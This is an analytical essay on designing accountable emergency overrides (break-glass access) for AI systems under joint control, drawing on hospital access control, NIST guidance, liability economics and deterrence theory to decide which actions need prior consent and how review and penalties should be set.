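# Accountable emergency overrides: tamper-evident logs and mandatory review after the fact

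## What an accountable override is and why joint control needs one

An accountable override lets one person act alone in an emergency on a system that normally requires several parties to agree. The person who uses it leaves a record, gives reasons and answers to the other parties afterwards. Hospitals call this break-glass access, after the glass over a fire alarm.

An AI system is under joint control when specified actions on it need the consent of more than one party, so that no company, official or intruder can carry them out alone. NIST, the US standards institute, describes a simple form of this in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for computer systems in general. Under "dual authorization", a privileged command runs only after two authorised people approve it, which makes it harder for one insider to do damage. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion less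 likely. It also tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when an immediate response is needed to protect the public or the environment.

### A model with three controllers

Take an invented case. A company runs an AI model as a public service and shares control of it with an outside auditor and a government agency. Changes to the deployed model need the consent of two of the three. The company's duty officer, the employee on call at any hour, can override this rule alone in order to:

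- (a) suspend the service;
- (b) restore an earlier version of the model;
- (c) lift a safety restriction during an attack, for instance a rule against analysing malicious code when the defenders need that analysis;
- (d) unlock the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for instance to move them out of a data centre that intruders have entered. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights, and has the hardware, can run the model without asking the other parties.

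Suppose a duty officer discovers an attack at three in the morning. She has the company's consent and needs one more, from either the auditor or the agency. If each answers within the hour seven times out of ten, independently of the other, the chance that neither answers in time is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. The real chance is probably higher, because a public holiday or a network failure can keep both from answering, and an attacker can choose the hour. Even if both answer, they may deadlock, with each waiting for the other's opinion.

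The three parties can decide in advance what happens then. If they require the duty officer to wait for consent, they accept the damage caused by delay. If they let the company act freely whenever it declares an emergency, joint control lasts only as long as the company wants it to. The remaining option is to let the company act but require it to answer afterward for what it did. *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) describes the same dilemma in ordinary computer systems, where too little access amounts to a denial of service for people trying to do their jobs and too much makes breaches more likely.

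A night rota at the auditor and the agency would reduce the problem, and the parties should probably try that first. It would not help if an outage cut off everyone on the rota.

### From the records room to the federal catalogue

Hospitals had an override before they had a name for it. *How to break access control in a controlled manner* (Ferreira, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, 2006) describes how a staff member could walk into the medical records room and read whatever was there. He was punished only if someone saw him and found his behaviour suspicious.

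Electronic records removed that option, and hospitals then had to build a way around their own access controls. *Break-Glass* (2004), a medical equipment industry white paper by the Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee, limited the term to emergency access for operators when the normal login fails. The system that Ferreira and colleagues designed for a university hospital in Porto also covered people who could log in but lacked the necessary permissions. When a doctor searches for a patient whose record her profile does not allow her to open, the system offers to let her in anyway and warns her that it will record everything she does. It then freezes until she declines, or accepts and picks a reason. If she accepts, the system notifies her superiors and records the whole exchange. The designers wanted "maximum freedom" of access together with "maximum responsibility" for exceptional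 actions.

Current break-the-glass systems differ in which restrictions they let users override. The American Medical Association (AMA) describes a feature for charts under heightened restrictions. The user authenticates again and documents a specific reason, and designated staff monitor each access. Many hospital employees are patients where they work, so part of the risk is that colleagues will look at their charts out of curiosity. HealtheConnections' *Break the Glass Emergency Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) covers a case closer to joint control, because the missing permission is the patient's to give. Users of this health information exchange may open a record without the patient's consent only in a medical emergency, and organisations that do not routinely manage emergencies cannot use the function.

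Computer security arrived at the idea from a different problem. *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999) opens with a user who arrives early to meet a deadline, finds that the printer configuration has changed, and cannot find the administrator. The user is not normally allowed to edit the configuration file, and obeying that rule means missing the deadline. Povey sorts actions into three kinds. The system explicitly allows legitimate actions and explicitly forbids dangerous ones, while questionable actions may be proper but need privileges that the user lacks. Conventional access control is pessimistic and refuses whatever the administrator did not authorise beforehand. Povey's optimistic version grants the questionable actions and records them. The administrator reviews them later, repairs any damage, and can punish a user who acted badly or withdraw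 the privilege. A companion paper from the same year used the term "optimistic security" in its title.

Povey's optimistic approach required each action to have a compensating action that would return the data to a valid state. The system also had to write the details of both to an append-only log, which accepts new entries but allows no changes to old ones. Povey built a prototype, tudo, which saved enough information about changed files for an administrator to roll back a privileged session. He acknowledged that if a user loosened the permissions on the password file, tudo could restore them, but the administrator could never be sure what the user had done in the meantime. Unlocked weights present the same problem, because the company can lock them again in a minute but can't tell by doing so whether someone has taken a copy out of the company.

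Povey thought optimistic access suited collaborative, time-critical work such as health care, but that in accounting the risk of fraud outweighed the benefits. For future work, he suggested guarding against misuse by requiring several people to request a questionable action before the system authorised it, which is again a form of joint consent.

*Information Accountability* (Weitzner, Abelson, Berners-Lee and colleagues, 2008) made the technique a general approach to privacy, copyright and surveillance. It observed that people mostly follow the law because they know the rules and expect consequences after the fact, while computer systems try to make violations impossible. It called for the use of information to be transparent enough for others to judge it against rules and hold misusers to account. Its model was the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which leaves credit bureaus largely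 free to collect data but restricts what anyone may do with the results. A lender who turns a customer down must identify the data behind the decision, the customer can demand corrections, and breaches carry strict penalties.

The argument carries over to joint control only in part. Weitzner and colleagues started from the premise that attempts to restrict information fail because it leaks, copies spread, and software infers what people tried to hide. Joint consent over a model can reliably stop any party from acting alone, but it may be slow, so the case for an override has to rest on emergencies. In the credit example, the rejected borrower knows he was rejected and has every reason to complain, whereas an auditor who sleeps through an override learns of it only if a record reaches her.

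*Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life* (Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues, 2011), which shares three authors with the earlier work, describes a hypothetical physician who treats another practice's patient in an emergency. To get temporary access to the patient's records, she presents her medical ID and a short description of the emergency, and both go into a log for periodic audit. Feigenbaum and colleagues expected the legal and professional repercussions of being caught to deter abuse, but they gave no data for this.

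US government guidance adopted the override in stages. An earlier version of the access-enforcement control, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AC-03 Access Enforcement*, only suggested that organisations consider a controlled, audited, manual override for emergencies and other serious events. By Revision 4 of SP 800-53, the override had become a separate control, AC-3(10). In the wording in CSF Tools' *AC-3*, an organisation "employs an audited override of automated access control mechanisms" under conditions it defines. The current wording also requires the organisation to name the roles that may use the override, and the accompanying discussion gives threats to human life or to critical missions as examples of when an override may be needed. CSF Tools shows no baseline (the standard set of controls required for systems at a given level of risk) for AC-3(10), which suggests that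 the control is optional.

Some security engineers would require prior consent even in an emergency. Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025), in *The Data Enclave Advantage*, a vendor's white paper, argue that accounts with permanent emergency powers often contribute to the incidents they exist to solve. They propose sending each break-glass request to several approvers, revoking the rights automatically after a short period and alerting the security team at once. Automatic expiry and instant alerts would improve any override, but access that needs prior approval is no longer an override, and they do not discuss what happens when the approvers fail to answer. Their evidence is also weaker than they suggest. They cite a breach at Microsoft as a case of emergency-style access gone wrong, but they report that the intruders got in through an old test account that had gathered privileges over the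 years.

### Recording, explaining, reviewing, sanctioning

People use "accountability" for at least four activities: recording, explaining, reviewing and sanctioning. A system can have some of them without the others. Suppose the duty officer lifts a safety restriction at 3.10. A log records her name, the action and the time. She explains her decision by saying that an attack was under way. The auditor and the agency then review whether there was an attack and whether she lifted more than she needed to. If they find misuse, the sanction could be a penalty for the company or the loss of the officer's override.

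The Porto hospital's policy covered the first two well, but the hospital was much less sure of the rest. When Ferreira and colleagues published, the hospital had not yet fully implemented the policy, and the tools for managing notifications were unfinished. Ferreira and colleagues worried that managers would receive too many notifications and stop checking them, and they had not settled how disciplinary action would work. AC-3(10) likewise covers the override and its audit records, while a different control in the catalogue covers the review of such records.

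Feigenbaum and colleagues place technical work on accountability on a spectrum from evidence through judgment to punishment, and note that many protocols deal only with evidence and judgment. They also report that scholars of public administration disagree over whether accountability means giving an account of oneself or includes sanctions. Weitzner (2008), in an outline of his research group's work at MIT, takes the second view: "Accountability means that actions get tied to consequences." His definition is the useful one for an override that is meant to deter.

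The formal definition that Feigenbaum and colleagues discuss calls someone accountable under a policy if any violation brings some chance, however small, of actual or possible punishment. A one-in-a-million chance is enough, so an override can be accountable and still deter nobody. How large the chance and the penalty must be to deter misuse is a separate calculation. The test for punishment is stricter, because it requires the violator to end up worse off than if the violation and everything it caused had never happened. By that test, a thief who sells a stolen book for $5,000 and pays a $1,000 fine has not been punished, and neither has a company that keeps most of what it gained from misusing an override.

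### Hashes, signatures and split keys

The technical parts of an accountable override use a few cryptographic tools. One is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a very different one. For a secure hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. An auditor who keeps only the hash of last night's override record can therefore detect any later edit to the record.

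A digital signature lets anyone check that a particular key signed exactly this text. The duty officer signs the record with a private key, which she keeps secret, and everyone else can check the signature with the matching public key. Log designs combine hashes and signatures to give outsiders short proofs that the log contains an entry and has kept its older ones. Neither hashes nor signatures help if the officer's account of the attack was false when she signed it, or if she never made an entry.

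A split key is a secret divided among several holders so that a set number of them must cooperate to use it. To let any two of three holders recover a secret number *s*, the person splitting it picks a random number *a* and gives the holders *s* + *a*, *s* + 2*a* and *s* + 3*a*. If *s* is 7 and *a* is 5, the shares are 12, 17 and 22. The first two holders recover the secret by doubling the first share and subtracting the second: 24 − 17 = 7. Any other pair can recover it with a similar calculation. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a prime, so that a single share reveals nothing about *s*. More elaborate schemes let the holders produce a joint signature without assembling the key.

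If a split key enforces the two-of-three rule, the company cannot act with its share alone. The override then needs a second way to take the same action, and the parties have to build it and decide what must happen before the company can use it.

### What review has to achieve

The central question is whether review after the fact deters misuse well enough to replace prior consent. A rough comparison, made for each action separately, shows what the answer depends on. Let *e* be the number of genuine emergencies a year, *q* the chance that consent comes too late, and *D* the average damage from the delay. Let *m* be the number of misuses a year that the override would add, and *H* the average damage from each that nobody can undo. Leaving aside the running costs of either arrangement, the override is worth having when

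*m* × *H* < *e* × *q* × *D*.

Review can lower the left side by deterring people, which reduces *m*, and by allowing actions to be reversed, which reduces *H*. If an action is irreversible, such as copying the weights, review can help only through deterrence.

The works that established the idea mostly assumed a small *m*. Povey assumed that users generally behave well, that they seldom need to take questionable actions, and that an administrator can repair the damage. *From Legislation to Practice*, a 2010 hospital case study of break-the-glass, offers a little evidence. User logs indicated that the feature kept more unauthorised people from opening genetic reports. This suggests that the warning deters some people, but it doesn't show whether those who went ahead had good reasons, or whether some who turned back had a real need.

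A full answer would have to show that every use reaches the log, including uses the company would prefer to hide, and that reviewers learn enough to tell an emergency from a pretext. It would also have to show that reviewers actually examine the entries, that they can impose penalties greater than the gain from misuse, and that the remaining harm is tolerable. Usage data should support all of this. Evidence from hospitals is not enough, because the incentives differ. A doctor who reads a neighbour's file gains very little and may lose her career, whereas a company that unlocks a model's weights under a pretext might gain a great deal, and the duty officer named in the log may have been following instructions.

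## Decide which actions may be taken without prior consent

The balance between misuse and delay comes out differently for each action, so the parties have to sort the actions one by one before they build anything. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Describe each action as narrowly as the system can enforce, and split off any safer action it contains.
2. Work out the largest harm that one misuse could cause, and whether the other parties could undo it. If the harm would be both very large and permanent, the action always needs prior consent.
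3. Estimate how often consent would come too late and what the delay would cost. If the cost is small, keep prior consent.
4. If the cost is large, look for a faster way to get consent.
5. Open what remains to override, with limits on scope and duration.

Any action that the parties have not sorted needs prior consent. So does any action that would let the company alter the log or remove its reviewers.

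### Liability after harm, regulation before it

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared two ways of controlling dangerous activities: liability, which lets people act as they see fit but makes them pay for the harm they cause, and regulation, which constrains them beforehand. He argued that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the person who causes harm can pay for it, whether that person might avoid being sued, and what each method costs to administer. Prior consent resembles regulation, and review after the fact is closer to liability, except that reviewers can penalise an override that harmed nobody.

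Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, explains that the less an authority knows about the danger of an act, compared with the person who might commit it, the better it is to judge the act afterward. At three in the morning, the duty officer can see the alarms, while an auditor reached by phone knows only what the officer tells her. The auditor's consent adds little, and she could check the facts better a week later from the system's records. The agency may know more than the company about other risks, such as who is trying to steal model weights. In Shavell's example, the state knows that an insecticide causes cancer and the user does not, so the state can ban it or warn the user. The agency could likewise brief the company in advance, unless the information is secret.

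Better knowledge helps only if the company also expects to bear the harm. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell put this into a formula. Someone who might cause harm *h* spends *x* on care, and the chance of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. But the person pays only if someone sues, which happens with probability *r*, and can't pay more than his assets, *y*. He therefore minimises

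*x* + *p*(*x*) × *r* × min(*h*, *y*),

and takes too little care whenever *r* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*. Suppose that leaked weights would cause $50 billion of harm, and that the company owns $2 billion and has an even chance of escaping suit. It then weighs a loss of $1 billion, a fiftieth of the harm. Escape is a real possibility, because if stolen weights turn up in criminal hands two years after an override, nobody may be able to show which copy they came from.

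Reviewing every override, harmful or not, eases both problems. In an example from Shavell (2003), an act is worth 50 to the person who commits it and has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the person pays only when harm occurs, the threat deters them only if they have at least 500 to lose, since 10 per cent of 500 is 50. If they are sure to be penalised for the act itself, assets of 50 are enough. Neither penalty would deter a company that stood to gain more than it owned.

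Judging actions afterwards usually costs less to administer. Liability costs little to run until someone suffers harm, and Shavell (2012) adds that an examination triggered only by harm can be more detailed. Sometimes prevention is cheaper, though. Shavell contrasts a fence around a reservoir, which costs less than policing the shore for polluters, with a police officer in every car to stop bad driving. Requiring consent is similarly cheap for an action that the company needs twice a year, but expensive for one it needs every day, such as blocking an abusive customer's account. The parties should probably delegate such daily actions outright instead of calling each one an emergency.

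Shavell's 1983 model generally favours combining regulation with liability, so that people must meet a minimum standard and also pay for harm they cause. Liability gives some of them a reason to exceed the standard, so the regulator can set it lower than it otherwise would. The exception is when people have so few assets, or are so unlikely to be sued, that liability adds nothing to regulation. This suggests keeping prior consent as the normal rule for an AI system, relaxing it where later review has some deterrent effect, and never relaxing it for actions whose potential harm far exceeds what the company could pay.

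### Reversibility and the largest possible harm

The four factors leave out whether anyone can undo the harm. An action passes the reversibility test if the other parties could restore the earlier state without the company's help, and verify that they had done so, before the action did serious damage. The test covers the effects of an action as well as the action itself. A commentary in Gulf News notes that stopping an AI agent may not cancel a payment if the agent has already sent the instruction to another system. Likewise, if the duty officer lifts a safety restriction for an hour, she can restore it afterward, but nobody can take back the answers the model gave in that hour.

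*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) used similar criteria to find industries from which AI companies could learn. It focused mostly on biological agents and toxins, new chemicals and new pesticides, which resemble AI in how fast and far harm spreads and how hard it is to reverse. One recurring theme it found was limits on who inside an organisation may have access.

The parties should consider the largest harm an action could cause as well as the average. When that harm is very large, the decision depends on a guess about how often companies will misuse the power, which nobody has measured. Suppose an override would prevent $300 million a year of damage from delay, but each misuse would cause $20 billion of harm. The override would be worthwhile if the company misused it once in 200 years, an average harm of $100 million a year, but not if it misused it once in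 20 years, an average harm of $1 billion a year.

Waiting can also do permanent harm. If intruders are copying the weights while the duty officer tries to reach the auditor, nobody can undo that. The parties therefore have to apply the test to waiting as well as to acting, and look for a reversible step the officer could take in the meantime.

### Is stopping always safe?

Stopping a system usually passes the reversibility test, but giving someone a new capability often fails it. A company also has less incentive to misuse the power to suspend its own service, because it loses revenue and its users notice within minutes. It might profit from unlocking the weights, and outsiders might never find out. If the duty officer's credentials allow only suspension, a thief who steals them can cause nothing worse than an outage.

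Official advice treats stopping as the natural response to an emergency. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organisations to make sure they can rapidly "pull the plug" on an AI agent that behaves unexpectedly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Tsipursky (2026), in *Why AI Needs Brakes Before It Can Go Faster*, describes a bipartisan US bill that would make developers of powerful AI systems keep a shutdown mechanism ready. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that powerful systems run across many computers. An override to stop such a system must therefore name the servers and connections it covers.

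Suppose that a hospital uses the company's model at night to check brain scans for strokes, and a power grid operator uses it to forecast demand. An alarm suggests that intruders have tampered with the model, and the duty officer puts the chance that the alarm is genuine at 10 per cent. If it is, every hour of operation does 20 units of harm. Suspending the service does 3 units of harm an hour to patients and electricity customers. Leaving the model running does 0.1 × 20 = 2 units of harm an hour on average, so suspending it would be more harmful. If the hospital had a radiologist on call and the grid operator had kept its older forecasting software, suspending the service might do only 1 unit of harm an hour, and the officer should then suspend it.

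An emergency stop can affect people it was not aimed at, as a shutdown in June 2026 shows. The US government ordered Anthropic, an AI company, to bar foreign nationals from its two most advanced models. University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) says the company could not separate foreign from domestic users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Users in allied countries lost access without warning until 1 July. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, quotes Anthropic's complaint that the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that the shutdown frustrated cyber security customers just as such models were about to change how companies find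 and fix software flaws. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which probably softened the effect, but a hospital that relied on one of the disabled models and had no substitute would have fared worse.

Stopping the system is the safe choice only if the people who depend on it can manage without it for as long as the stop might last. The parties should list those users, test their fallbacks, and build a way to suspend the public service while keeping a restricted one running for hospitals and the power grid. The Surrey white paper similarly recommends that governments include the loss of access to advanced AI in their national risk registers.

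The parties also have to agree in advance who may restart the service. If a restart needs consent, a duty officer who learns at 3.20 that the alarm was false cannot undo her own stop, and the hospital must wait until an auditor wakes up. If she can restart it alone at any time, she may bring back a model that intruders have altered. One compromise is to let her cancel the stop within an hour if the model and its settings have not changed, and to require consent after that.

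### How often consent comes too late

Suppose that the auditor and the agency each answer within 30 minutes with probability 0.9, still independently. If the company needs consent from only one of them, the chance that neither answers in time falls from 9 per cent in the first example to 1 per cent. If it needs consent from both, the chance that both answer in time is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, which leaves a 19 per cent chance that at least one does not.

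In the comparison *m* × *H* < *e* × *q* × *D*, this chance of failure is *q*. With four emergencies a year and $10 million of damage from each delay, an override would prevent $400,000 of damage a year if the company needs only one answer, and $7.6 million, nineteen times as much, if it needs both. A refusal counts as an answer. If the duty officer could override an auditor who had refused, the company would have a veto over joint control, and delay would no longer be the reason for the override.

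The estimate does not hold when absences coincide. Suppose each party still answers 90 per cent of the time, but in 5 per cent of emergencies a public holiday or a network failure makes both unreachable. In the other 95 per cent, each answers with probability 0.9/0.95, or about 94.7 per cent. The table gives the chance that consent comes too late.

| Consent needed from | Independent absences | Both cut off in 5% of emergencies | Always absent together |
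|---|---|---|---|
| Either party | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| Both parties | 19% | 14.7% | 10% |

Coinciding absences make the lenient rule five to ten times less reliable and the strict rule slightly more reliable, because the failures overlap. An attacker who acts on a holiday, or disables the paging system first, can create conditions close to those in the right-hand column.

Separate response rates for the auditor and the agency won't show how often both fail to respond at the same time. To measure that, the parties need to run many unannounced drills at inconvenient hours and count the joint failures. Even if the true joint failure rate were 3 per cent, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 100 drills.

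The speed of the emergency matters as much as the response rate. The title of Lichtenberg's *Your company’s AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (2026), an article on a software vendor's shutdown product, describes an emergency that leaves no time to ask for consent and almost none for a human override, so only an automatic safeguard could act in time. At the other extreme, if attackers need a day to exploit a flaw, even slow approvers will answer first. An override is useful between these extremes, when the duty officer has time to act but the approvers may not have time to reply.

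### Faster ways to get consent

Deputies are the obvious remedy. If the auditor and the agency each appoint one, and each of the four people has an independent 90 per cent chance of answering, each organisation is reachable 99 per cent of the time. The company can then reach at least one organisation 99.99 per cent of the time and both 98 per cent of the time. The true gain is smaller because deputies in the same office share holidays and networks. Deputies also give an intruder more people to deceive. If each approver has a 1 per cent chance of falling for a false request, the chance that at least one does rises from 2 per cent with two approvers to 3.9 per cent with four.

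A standby approver, such as an outside organisation with a staffed night desk, handles shared outages better, especially if it is in another time zone and uses a different network. But it will know less about the system and may approve whatever the company asks for. The parties could let it approve only a short list of actions and have the auditor review its decisions.

A smaller emergency quorum helps when an action normally requires all three parties to agree, because requiring only two raises the chance of a timely answer from 81 to 99 per cent. When an action normally requires two, the only smaller quorum is one, which is the same as the override.

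The parties could also treat silence as consent. Gulf News reports a rule of this kind at OpenAI, under which the relevant activity should pause after the most severe monitoring alerts unless responders establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This works for actions that stop an activity, but it would be dangerous for actions that enable one, because an attacker could get the auditor's consent by keeping her from her phone.

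In their white paper, Bistolfi and colleagues propose requiring several approvers even for break-glass access. They worry mainly about stolen accounts, and cite a breach at the software company Retool in which attackers deceived an employee, took over an account with excessive privileges and altered customer data. If every powerful action had needed a second person's approval, the attackers would have had to deceive that person too.

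Requiring two people to approve an override makes it far more likely that someone will not answer, which would prolong the attack. Bistolfi and colleagues ask for several authorised individuals, who need not belong to different organisations, so the company could reduce that risk by putting two employees on duty in the same room. Requiring both to trigger the override would add about a minute. It would protect the other parties against a thief or a rogue officer, but not against the company, which can instruct both employees, so the override would still need outside review.

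### Sorting the duty officer's four actions

**(a) Suspending the service** can be allowed without prior consent if hospitals and the grid have a fallback or a restricted service that stays up. The override should cover only about the first 24 hours. By then the other parties will almost certainly have responded, and they can decide whether to continue the suspension.

**(b) Restoring an earlier version of the model** can remove safeguards, even though it seems cautious. An older version may lack a restriction that the auditor insisted on, and the company could claim an emergency to get rid of that restriction. The override should therefore cover only versions on a list that the other parties have approved, and they should remove a version from the list when someone finds a serious flaw in it. The company must keep the version it replaces so that the others can reverse the change.

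**(c) Lifting a safety restriction** should require prior consent in some cases, depending on the restriction and how narrowly the system can lift it. The rule against analysing malicious code is a reasonable candidate for override if the system can lift it just for named defenders, for a few hours, and keep a full record of their questions and the model's answers. If the system can't lift the rule without lifting it for every user, doing so should require prior consent. Lifting a restriction on help with biological weapons should always require prior consent, because the possible harm is enormous and it is hard to imagine an attack on the service that lifting it would repel.

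**(d) Unlocking the weights** always needs prior consent, because nobody can recall a copy, the harm could far exceed what the company owns, and the copy might never be traced to the override. Intruders have entered the data centre, but the duty officer can deal with most of the emergency without unlocking the weights. She can suspend the service and clear the unlocked weights from the machines' memory so that intruders can't take them from there. She can also send an encrypted copy, which is useless without the key, to a site that the parties have chosen in advance. She cannot start the model at the new site on her own. If neither the auditor nor the agency answers, the service stays down until one of them does, and anyone who relies on it has to use the fallback.

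## Set the review rate and penalties so that misuse does not pay

Three of the duty officer's four actions are now open to override, at least in part. For those, the other parties have given up the power to refuse, so they must rely on the company expecting to lose more from misuse than it would gain. The standard way to calculate this comes from the economist Gary Becker, whose *Crime and punishment* (1968) treated law enforcement as a choice of two quantities: the probability of discovering an offence and convicting the offender, and the size of the punishment.

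### The deterrence condition

Suppose that the company gains *G* from misusing the override and loses *S* if the other parties punish it. If the chance of punishment is *P*, the company's average gain is *G* − *P* × *S*, so it loses on average when *P* × *S* is larger than *G*. This is enough to deter a company that cares only about the average, but a company close to bankruptcy might misuse the override anyway.

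Before the company loses anything, reviewers have to examine the override and recognise it as misuse, and someone has to impose a sanction. Call the chance of review *v*, the chance that review recognises misuse *k*, and the chance that a sanction follows recognition *c*. Each is the chance of one step given that the step before it happened, so *P* is their product, and misuse is unattractive when

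*v* × *k* × *c* × *S* > *G*.

Suppose a company gains 100 from each misuse and the sanction, *S*, is 1,000. Reviewers examine every use, recognise misuse 30 per cent of the time, and impose a sanction in half the cases they recognise. The expected penalty is 1 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 150, which deters misuse because it exceeds the gain. If reviewers examine only half the uses, the expected penalty falls to 75, and the company makes an average profit of 25 on each misuse. The break-even review rate is two-thirds. *S* covers everything the company loses when it is caught, so if it must return the 100 it gained, a fine of 900 brings the total to 1,000.

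The table compares some other arrangements, with the gain and the sanction unchanged.

| Arrangement | *v* | *k* | *c* | Expected penalty | Deters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 150 | Yes |
| Reviewers examine half the uses | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 75 | No |
| A fifth of uses never reach the log | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 120 | Yes |
| Reviewers believe most false excuses | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 50 | No |
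| Sanctions rarely follow | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 30 | No |

A perfect log lets reviewers find every use. It also helps them recognise some kinds of misuse, because it shows whether the officer's commands went beyond the permitted scope. But the officer can still enter a false reason, and the auditor may lack the time to read the log or the courage to act on it. In the last two rows of the table, the officer still expects to gain from misuse, even though the log records every use and reviewers examine them all.

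The review rate, *v*, is the easiest of these numbers to set. Becker argued that because fighting crime also costs money, the best amount of crime for society is the one that minimises the total loss, which is usually above zero (summarised in Fleury 2019, *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*). The same reasoning justifies spot checks on an action that happens thousands of times a day. But if a company uses its override only four times a year, reviewing every use costs little compared with the harm one misuse could do, so *v* should be 1.

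The value of *k* is much harder to know, because nobody counts the misuses that reviewers fail to recognise. One way to estimate it is to mix staged records, some describing misuse, into the reviewers' work. If they recognise 9 of 30 staged misuses, the best estimate is 0.3, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.48. The expected penalty in the example is then between 85 and 240, and at the lower end it is less than the gain from misuse. The staged misuses also have to be as well disguised as real ones, which is hard to judge.

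### Heavy penalties in place of review

Since only the product of the review rate and the penalty matters, the parties could in theory spend less on reviewers and raise the penalty. If they reviewed one use in a hundred, a penalty above about 66,700 would deter the same misuse. But the company may be unable to pay that much, and people may not respond to an unlikely penalty as the formula assumes.

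*S* cannot exceed the company's assets, which also capped what it would pay in Shavell's model of liability. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, called a party that cannot pay in full "judgment proof". The company in the earlier example has $2 billion of assets, so with a 15 per cent chance of punishment its largest expected penalty is $300 million, and any misuse worth more than that pays. If punishment were certain, the limit would rise to $2 billion.

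Writers on liability had often used the same terms for offenders who cannot pay and offenders who are not caught. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating the two in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. To deter misuse of an override, the parties can ask a poor company to set money aside in advance, but if reviewers seldom recognise misuse, a larger deposit only partly makes up for the missed cases.

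Governments sometimes require firms to hold minimum assets or liability insurance before they take up a dangerous activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that such requirements can shut out parties with few assets who ought to take part, and that insurance weakens a customer's incentive to be careful when the insurer cannot observe that care. For an override, a bond is probably the better tool. The company deposits money with an outside holder and forfeits it if reviewers find misuse. The parties should forbid the company to insure itself against deliberate misuse, since the insurer would then pay the penalty.

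Most of the money at risk should be the company's. A duty officer has far less to lose than the company, and if she was following instructions, the company can quietly repay her fine.

Research on crime also favours frequent review over heavy penalties. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, who reviewed this research, concluded in *Deterrence* (2017) that the certainty of apprehension deters more effectively than the severity of the punishment. This refines the older view, which stressed the certainty of punishment. In *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's earlier work, the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, says that even draconian punishment does little to deter criminals who see only a slim chance of being caught. Real offenders apparently do not treat a 1 per cent chance of losing 100,000 as equal to a certain loss of 1,000, as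 the formula does.

How far this applies to an AI company is uncertain. A company with lawyers and a finance department may weigh a remote but ruinous penalty more carefully than a burglar does. Nagin himself, quoted by the National Institute of Justice, says that measured deterrent effects "range from none to seemingly very large". His conclusion probably fits the duty officer, alone and under pressure, better than the company's board.

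### Cheating that is caught with a known probability

Cryptographers have built protocols around the same idea. In secure multiparty computation, parties who distrust one another compute a joint result, such as their total losses from cyber attacks, without revealing their individual figures. Designers traditionally assumed either that everyone follows the protocol or that some parties will cheat in any way they can. Protecting against such cheating is slow and takes a lot of computing resources.

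*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) introduced an opponent between these extremes, who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. A protocol for this setting guarantees at least a stated probability that honest parties will detect any attempt to cheat, but it need not make cheating impossible.

Cut and choose is one technique that provides such a guarantee. One party prepares ten scrambled copies of the computation. The other picks nine at random, has them opened, checks them, and uses the tenth. If the first party rigs one copy, it has a 9 in 10 chance of being caught, because it escapes only if that copy is the one left closed. Rigging more than one copy makes detection certain.

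Even a modest chance of detection can be useful. *From Passive to Covert Security at Low Cost* (Damgård, Geisler and Nielsen, 2009) presents a protocol that catches cheating with probability 1/4, provided that most of the parties are honest. It takes roughly twice as much work to run as a protocol designed for parties who all follow the rules, plus an overhead that depends only on the number of inputs. To deter cheating, the sanction has to exceed four times the gain if every detected cheat is punished, or eight times the gain if only half are.

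The designer of an override can use the same method of stating a detection probability and setting the penalty to match. However, the guarantee applies only to rules that a computer can check, such as whether the officer restored a version on the approved list. No theorem gives a minimum *k* for matters of judgment, such as whether she honestly believed that an attack was under way.

### Penalties that frighten honest officers

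Reviewers also sometimes mistake proper use for misuse. An officer may suspend the service because of an alarm that turns out to be false, and reviewers who know it was false may call her decision misuse. If she expects this, she will wait for consent even in a real emergency, and the override will not serve its purpose. Becker said in a later lecture that the state should consider the likelihood of punishing innocent people as well as the deterrence of guilty ones.

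The deterrence condition can be extended to cover this. Suppose for simplicity that the officer herself would receive the gain from misuse and pay the sanction. Let *f* be the chance that reviewers wrongly condemn an honest use, and let *B* be what she personally gains by acting in a real emergency, such as the respect of her colleagues. She acts only if

*B* > *v* × *f* × *c* × *S*.

Raising the review rate or the sanction increases the expected penalty for honest and dishonest officers in the same proportion. A sanction can therefore deter misuse without deterring honest use only if *k*/*f* is greater than *G*/*B*. For example, if an officer gains three times as much from misuse as from honest use, reviewers must be more than three times as likely to penalize misuse as honest use.

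With the original numbers, the sanction has to exceed 667 to deter misuse. But if *f* is 0.1 and *B* is 30, an honest officer stops acting once the sanction exceeds 600, so no sanction can deter misuse without also deterring honest use. If better evidence lets reviewers recognise 60 per cent of misuses and wrongly condemn only 5 per cent of honest uses, any sanction between about 333 and 1,200 deters only misuse. In that case, spending money on investigators is worth more than raising the sanction.

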